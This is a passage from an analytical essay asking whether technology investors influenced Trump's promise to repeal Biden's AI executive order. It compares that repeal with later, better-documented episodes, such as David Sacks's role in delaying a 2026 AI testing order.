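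In May the party and the Trump campaign named three people to lead the platform committee: Randy Evans, a former ambassador; Russ Vought, Trump's former budget director; and Ed Martin, a conservative activist (Republican National Committee, *RNC, Trump Campaign Announce Leadership for 2024 Republican National Convention's Platform Committee*, 2024). None came from the technology industry. In practice Trump's campaign controlled the text, and by the end of June it was planning a "streamlined" document, as Keith (2024) reported in *Trump team plans to pare down Republican Party platform ahead of convention*.

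Vince Haley, an aide from Trump's first term, oversaw the small team that wrote the platform, and Trump edited the draft. According to WBUR's *How Trump's values became the Republican party platform*, a radio discussion from the week of the convention, the delegates had to give up their phones when they met. Trump told them over a speakerphone that they would pass the document quickly, and two hours later they had passed it without considering an amendment. The presenter, Meghna Chakrabarti, found passages on deportation, schools and oil drilling that matched Trump's speeches almost word for word. The AI passage only partly fits that pattern, because Trump had promised the repeal at Cedar Rapids but had given a different reason for it.

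Haley may have worked on both versions. Axios' *Trump's new policy wonks are proteges of Stephen Miller and Newt Gingrich* (2024) reported that he and fellow speechwriter Ross Worthington wrote the first drafts of Trump's policy videos and of the policy text on the campaign's website. Both men had worked in the White House under Stephen Miller, Trump's long-serving adviser on immigration.

Horowitz's statement that Trump wrote the AI passage himself is consistent with this. Wake Up To Politics' *Breaking down the 2024 GOP platform* also mentioned reports that Trump had written parts of the platform, and noted his habits of capitalisation throughout. Horowitz may have been flattering a candidate he was about to endorse. Still, if his firm had supplied the words, he could have taken some of the credit, but he gave it all to Trump.

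Outside groups normally lobby the committee that writes a party's platform, as the presidential historian Tevi Troy explained in the WBUR discussion. Because so few people were involved in 2024, most lobbyists had little chance to influence the text, but anyone who could talk to Trump directly had an unusually good chance. Andreessen and Horowitz could have suggested the word "innovation" at their dinner with him, but Trump could equally have taken it from Republican politicians who had been using it for months.

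### Drafts for a second term

In mid-July The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) reported that Trump's allies had drafted an order that might follow the repeal. The order would start a series of large military AI projects, immediately review "unnecessary and burdensome regulations", and create "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries. An anonymous source said that employees of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank run by former Trump officials, had worked on the draft.

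The institute replied that the document was not its official position and that it did not coordinate with any campaign. Trump's campaign pointed to an earlier statement that only Trump and his authorised staff could announce policy. The Post noted that military contractors such as Palantir, Anduril and Scale would probably benefit, and that key executives at those companies had supported Trump. The draft is therefore a reasonable place to look for industry influence, although the fact that these companies would benefit doesn't show that they wrote it. The draft also dealt with what would replace the Biden order, and it came seven months after Trump had promised the repeal. It even kept the idea of evaluating AI models, but proposed that industry do it.

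The institute appears again in accounts of how Trump's staff prepared for his first day. Reuters' *Trump plans 25 'big splash' orders on inauguration day* (2024) cited four sources who said Miller was coordinating the work. His team was using lists of draft orders from the America First Policy Institute, the Heritage Foundation and the Conservative Partnership Institute, all conservative organisations in Washington. People were drafting orders at those think tanks and at Trump's base in Palm Beach. The sources described orders on immigration, energy, schools and diversity programmes but did not mention AI.

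Miller and other loyalists began devising orders almost as soon as they left office in 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Welcome to the Thunderdome’* (2025). That was more than two years before Biden signed the AI order, so its repeal must have been a late addition to their plans. Political Wire's *Stephen Miller Has Built More Power Than Ever* (2025) quoted a New York Times report that Miller was overseeing the drafting team "in secrecy", which may be why so little is known about individual items. Shortly before the inauguration, Miller briefed Republicans in Congress. Mattingly wrote in CNN's *Trump’s team outlines suite of executive orders to top lawmakers* that many of the orders would reverse Biden's and that Trump wanted to check off dozens of campaign priorities.

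Repealing the AI order met both descriptions. Somebody checking Biden's orders against a list of Trump's promises would have marked it for revocation without prompting from an investor. But none of these reports identifies who marked it, and an institute that had worked on AI policy was supplying drafts, so industry could have influenced Miller's team through the think tanks.

### What defenders of the claim can reply

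The tech right could have influenced the pledge before endorsing Trump. Andreessen Horowitz published its letter a month before the Cedar Rapids rally, and Trump's speechwriters could have read it or the press coverage without meeting anyone from the firm. But NetChoice and the Koch group were also early enough to have influenced the pledge, and Trump used none of the letter's arguments about small companies and open-source models.

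The change of wording between December and July is better evidence for the defenders. Clark (2025), in *The 'Little Tech Agenda' Becomes a Manifesto for Trump 2.0*, argued that the platform took up the issues in Andreessen and Horowitz's essay, published only three days earlier. The AI promise immediately follows one to end the Democrats' "Crypto crackdown", another of the firm's main causes. That supports the middle claim, that the investors reshaped the promise. The support would be stronger if the word "innovation" had originated with the investors, but Szabo used it on the day Biden signed the order, the Koch group's analyst two weeks later, and Mace at her hearing in March.

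It is similarly hard to trace the phrase "Radical Leftwing ideas" to Musk. In November 2024 The Washington Times (2024) described him as fuelling Republican resistance to woke AI. After the inauguration Fortune (2025) connected the replacement order's language about "human flourishing" with the campaign's promise and found it in line with Musk's views. He probably did more than anyone to make woke AI a popular complaint. But Republicans had long attacked left-wing ideas, and the attorneys general had accused Biden's officials of wanting to shape AI models to their liking months before Musk endorsed Trump.

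Defenders can also point to the survey that found support for AI safety standards in both parties, and to an Ipsos poll, cited by The New York Review of Books, in which 83 per cent of respondents did not trust AI companies to develop the technology responsibly. If voters wanted safety rules, donors look like the natural explanation for Trump's promise to remove some.

But people can want safety standards and still dislike this particular order, especially after being told that Biden would use AI to censor conservatives. The surveys also recorded what people said about AI when asked, not how much they would mind if a candidate disagreed with them. Trump was speaking to Republicans in Iowa before a primary contest, and cancelling a Biden policy was unlikely to lose him their votes.

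### Removing the tech right from 2024

Trump had already pledged to repeal the order in December 2023, so he would have made that promise even if Andreessen, Horowitz, Musk and Sacks had stayed out of politics in 2024 and there had been no endorsements, money or dinner at Bedminster. Cruz and Thune would still have objected to its use of the Defense Production Act, and the attorneys general would probably have sent the same letter.

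It is less certain that the platform would have promised the repeal without the investors, but it probably would have in some form, because Haley's team drew heavily on Trump's speeches. The wording might have put censorship first and said less about innovation. The neighbouring promise on cryptocurrency seems less likely without the investors. The America First Policy Institute might also have written a plan for replacing the order that offered technology companies fewer benefits.

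By the time Trump won, observers already expected him to keep the promise. The Washington Times noted that he had been making it for nearly a year, and Adam Thierer, a critic of Biden's order at the free-market R Street Institute, said he fully expected Trump to repeal and replace it. In the Washington Examiner's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Thierer had earlier called the platform's promise an "unsurprising backlash" to Biden's attempt to make AI policy alone. Once Trump was president and had Miller's list, he only had to sign the repeal.

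The investors could still have affected when Trump repealed the order or how much of it he repealed. In January 2025 Mehra thought it unclear whether Trump would revoke all or only part of the order, and whether he would make it a priority. Without wealthy supporters who cared about the subject, his staff might have waited a few weeks or kept the uncontroversial sections. But the investors complained mainly about the reporting requirement and open-source models. Trump revoked the whole order, including the instructions to agencies that Mace had liked, which fits his blanket promise at Cedar Rapids at least as well as it fits their lobbying.

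Without Musk, the repeal might even have been slightly more likely. In November 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that a former Democratic congressman helped found, was collecting signatures urging Trump to appoint Musk as his special adviser on AI. Its head of government affairs praised Musk for having "consistently sounded the alarm" about the technology's risks. If anyone close to Trump was going to suggest keeping part of the order, it was more likely to be Musk than Miller.

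Clark's publication, Broadband Breakfast, argued that Trump would not have won the election without Musk's support. If so, the order might have survived without the tech right, because Kamala Harris would have been president and would presumably have kept it. But by that reasoning, Musk was equally responsible for Trump's first-day orders on immigration and everything else that followed from the victory. People who say the tech right drove the repeal usually mean that its members wanted this order gone and persuaded Trump to revoke it, which an election result cannot establish.

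## What documented influence on AI policy looks like

After Trump took office, technology investors and executives influenced his AI policy several times in ways that officials or reporters described in detail. Those episodes provide a standard for judging the revocation of 20 January 2025, since no reporter seems to have found out who put the Biden order on the list of orders to revoke.

### The replacement order and the action plan

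David Sacks was in the Oval Office on 23 January 2025 when Trump signed the replacement order. Axios quoted him saying that the policy was to make America "the world capital in artificial intelligence". The Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the passage of the order that makes the "Special Advisor for AI and Crypto", Sacks's post, one of three officials responsible for producing an AI action plan within 180 days. The others were Trump's science adviser and national security adviser.

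This is firm evidence of Sacks's position but weaker evidence that he wrote the order. Trump had announced his appointment seven weeks earlier, so Sacks had time to help draft it. But a president can ask an adviser to speak at a signing and carry out an order that someone else wrote.

In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2025 order, Trump says he revoked Biden's policy "pursuant to" the replacement order. That wording conflates the two January orders, and anyone who relies on it will wrongly link Sacks to the revocation.

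The White House published the action plan on 23 July 2025. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a congressional hearing, says the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy led the work. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, had held senior technology posts in Trump's first term. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser who worked under Sacks, "shaped" the plan, according to Constantin's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (2026). Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, so a former colleague of Andreessen's helped make this policy from inside the White House.

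These connections were visible at the launch, which Sacks's podcast, All-In, co-hosted. Goldman (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, described the event as a victory lap for "accelerationists", people who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible with little regulation. Trump issued three orders that day, one of which required agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

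The R Street Institute's *Can Trump Hold the Tech Right and Populist Right Together?* counts Kratsios as a member of the tech right. If he is one, members of the group ran the whole drafting process. The plan was still not purely accelerationist. It recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the new name for Biden's AI Safety Institute, evaluate advanced models for risks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it called for research into keeping AI systems under human control. The House committee noted that many proposals from a bipartisan task force in December 2024 matched the plan and that officials had drawn on more than 10,000 public comments, so knowing who wrote the plan is not enough to establish whose ideas it contains.

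### The order against state AI laws

The clearest evidence of authorship concerns the order Trump signed on 11 December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. Roll Call's *With executive order, Trump moves to undo state AI laws* reports that at the public signing Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary, called his colleague Sacks one of the order's "key players and key authors".

The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration disliked. Sacks was to work with the Federal Communications Commission, which would consider a national reporting standard for AI, and with the Federal Trade Commission, which would explain when federal rules against deception override state AI laws. He and Kratsios also had to draft a proposal for Congress to replace state laws with a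 national framework.

Sacks had allies in this. Senator Ted Cruz had led the campaign to stop states regulating AI, and NetChoice, the trade association that attacked the Biden order on the day of its signing, applauded. But Congress had just left a pause on state AI laws out of its defence policy bill, despite a late push by the White House. *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* (Mitchell, 2026) lists Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri among the Republicans who objected.

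Mitchell's title comes from Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, who was describing the right's dispute over AI. Bannon and other populists feared for workers' jobs, groups concerned with family life wanted protection for children, and China hawks objected to selling advanced chips to Beijing. Bannon called the White House technology office "basically captive" to Silicon Valley's oligarchs. Tim Estes, who runs a company that sells child-safe AI, estimated that these groups made up at least 80 per cent of Trump's base, but he gave no source. The December order promised that the proposal to Congress would leave lawful state rules on child safety alone, perhaps as a concession to these critics. The conflict continued, and Platformer noted that by spring 2026 Trump's officials were pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI bills.

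Influence is easier to detect when it has to overcome opposition. In December 2025 Trump sided with Sacks against a governor and a senator from his own party. The Biden order had no comparable Republican defenders. When nearly everyone around a president favours a decision, it is hard to tell who persuaded him, or whether anyone needed to.

### The order Trump declined to sign

The strongest evidence that an investor changed Trump's mind dates from May 2026. Anthropic had limited the release of its Mythos model because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software, and officials responded by drafting an order on AI and cybersecurity. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) examines a leaked draft. It allowed developers to choose whether to give the government access to their most advanced models before release, for up to 90 days, and expressly ruled out compulsory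 licensing.

Trump was due to sign it on the afternoon of 21 May in front of the heads of leading AI companies. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington.

Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) attributed their Politico report, *White House yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, to a senior White House official and two people familiar with the matter, all anonymous. Sacks had left his government job in late March but attended briefings on the order in the week of the planned signing and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it, according to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. On the morning of the signing, he called Trump without White House staff knowing and argued that voluntary testing would work like a licensing system in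 practice and that a later administration could make it compulsory.

Other reports said more people influenced the decision. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* attributed it to pressure from Musk, Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, citing unnamed "people familiar with the matter". It also described sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. The Washington Post gave a similar account, also from anonymous sources. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that all three men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning.

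Musk called the story false. He wrote that he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. According to Pigman's AFP report *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026), Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg. Sacks's investment firm did not immediately comment, according to PYMNTS's *Trump Puts Planned AI Order on Hold* (2026), and neither report includes a denial from him. The evidence against Sacks is therefore good. For Musk and Zuckerberg, it is disputed whether they spoke to Trump before he decided, which matters most because a later conversation could not have caused the decision.

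Even here, Trump's own views are a rival explanation. One of Axios's sources said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Trump told reporters that he disliked "certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. But his staff had sent out the invitations, so they evidently expected him to sign, and he dropped the plan within hours of a call from someone who opposed it. There is no comparable report from January 2025 of Trump planning to keep the Biden order and changing his mind after an investor intervened.

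The victory was brief. Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, revived the proposal with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Trump signed it on 2 June, this time in private. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, the government's period of early access fell from 90 days to 30 and little else of substance changed.

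Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quoted a source who credited Sacks with shortening the testing period and keeping the scheme voluntary, and who said he had pushed for the language against licensing. But the draft leaked in May was already voluntary and contained the same sentence about licensing. Either Sacks had won those points earlier or the source gave him too much credit. His call on 21 May seems to have gained the industry a twelve-day delay and helped cut the testing period by two thirds. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reported that he then praised the signed order for forbidding a new licensing regime.

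### Where the accelerationists lost ground

The administration had already returned to testing models before release. In early May, Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI said they would give the government early access to their models. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to increase the number of companies that could use Mythos from about 50 to about 120. In this one case, Trump's staff went further than the Biden order, which gave officials no say over who could use a model.

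Sacks and his allies could not prevent this, largely because Mythos had alarmed security officials. Republican opinion did not favour them either. More than 60 of Trump's supporters, including Bannon, signed a letter urging him to make testing compulsory. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, 79 per cent of Republican voters favoured government safety tests before release. Sacks was also no longer running the policy. Wiles was the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months before her departure, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*.

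That autumn Trump wavered on the risks of AI. In mid-September Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, interrupted an onstage interview at the All-In podcast's conference to take a call from Trump, who told the cheering audience that fears of an AI catastrophe were a "hoax". Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, treated the scene as a sign of how close the podcast's circle had grown to the president. A few days later Trump announced an "AI force" and a new AI czar. He promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry, but also to look out for "BAD" (*Trump says he will appoint a new AI adviser, without providing details*, 2026).

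Then, on 29 September, he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including Meta and Musk's SpaceX, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

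Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of the new task force, the Washington Examiner reported in October. The job did not go to an investor, though people had suggested Chamath Palihapitiya, Sacks's co-host, for AI czar. In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters. Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. An adviser who wanted no oversight and one who wanted compulsory testing could each have claimed only partial success with him.

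Sacks has kept his access to Trump. In September Basu described him as an outside adviser who could speak directly to Trump and who co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, on which Andreessen and Zuckerberg also sit. He still led that council on 6 November, according to *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026). By then he was opposing AI companies' calls for the government to coordinate a slowdown, which he called "regulatory capture", the same complaint Horowitz had made about the Biden order.

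### Reasoning from 2026 back to 2023

None of this by itself shows that the tech right influenced Trump's promise at Cedar Rapids in December 2023. The phone call of May 2026 worked because Sacks had spent a year as Trump's adviser and could reach him on the morning of a signing. Neither he nor Andreessen had any such position when Trump made the promise. Their later success may also reflect Trump's own views as much as their influence. A president who already disliked regulation would naturally appoint an adviser who agreed, and would then often appear to be taking that adviser's advice.

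The lack of similar reporting about January 2025 is harder to interpret. Officials told journalists about Sacks's call, probably in part because he had gone behind their backs and ruined weeks of their work. Repealing the Biden order did not undo any of the Trump team's work, and Stephen Miller's staff had prepared the first-day orders in secrecy. An investor could have spoken to them privately without anyone leaking it. However, Andreessen and Horowitz had talked openly about their dinner with Trump, and they claimed only to have confirmed his promise.

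The later cases make the middle claim easier to believe. Sacks and his allies were best at changing the details and timing of policies, and they succeeded most easily when Trump was already inclined to agree. If a phone call could help shorten a testing period in 2026, the dinner at Bedminster could have strengthened or reworded a promise Trump had already made. Establishing that would require a draft of the Republican platform from before the dinner, or an aide who remembers why the wording changed.
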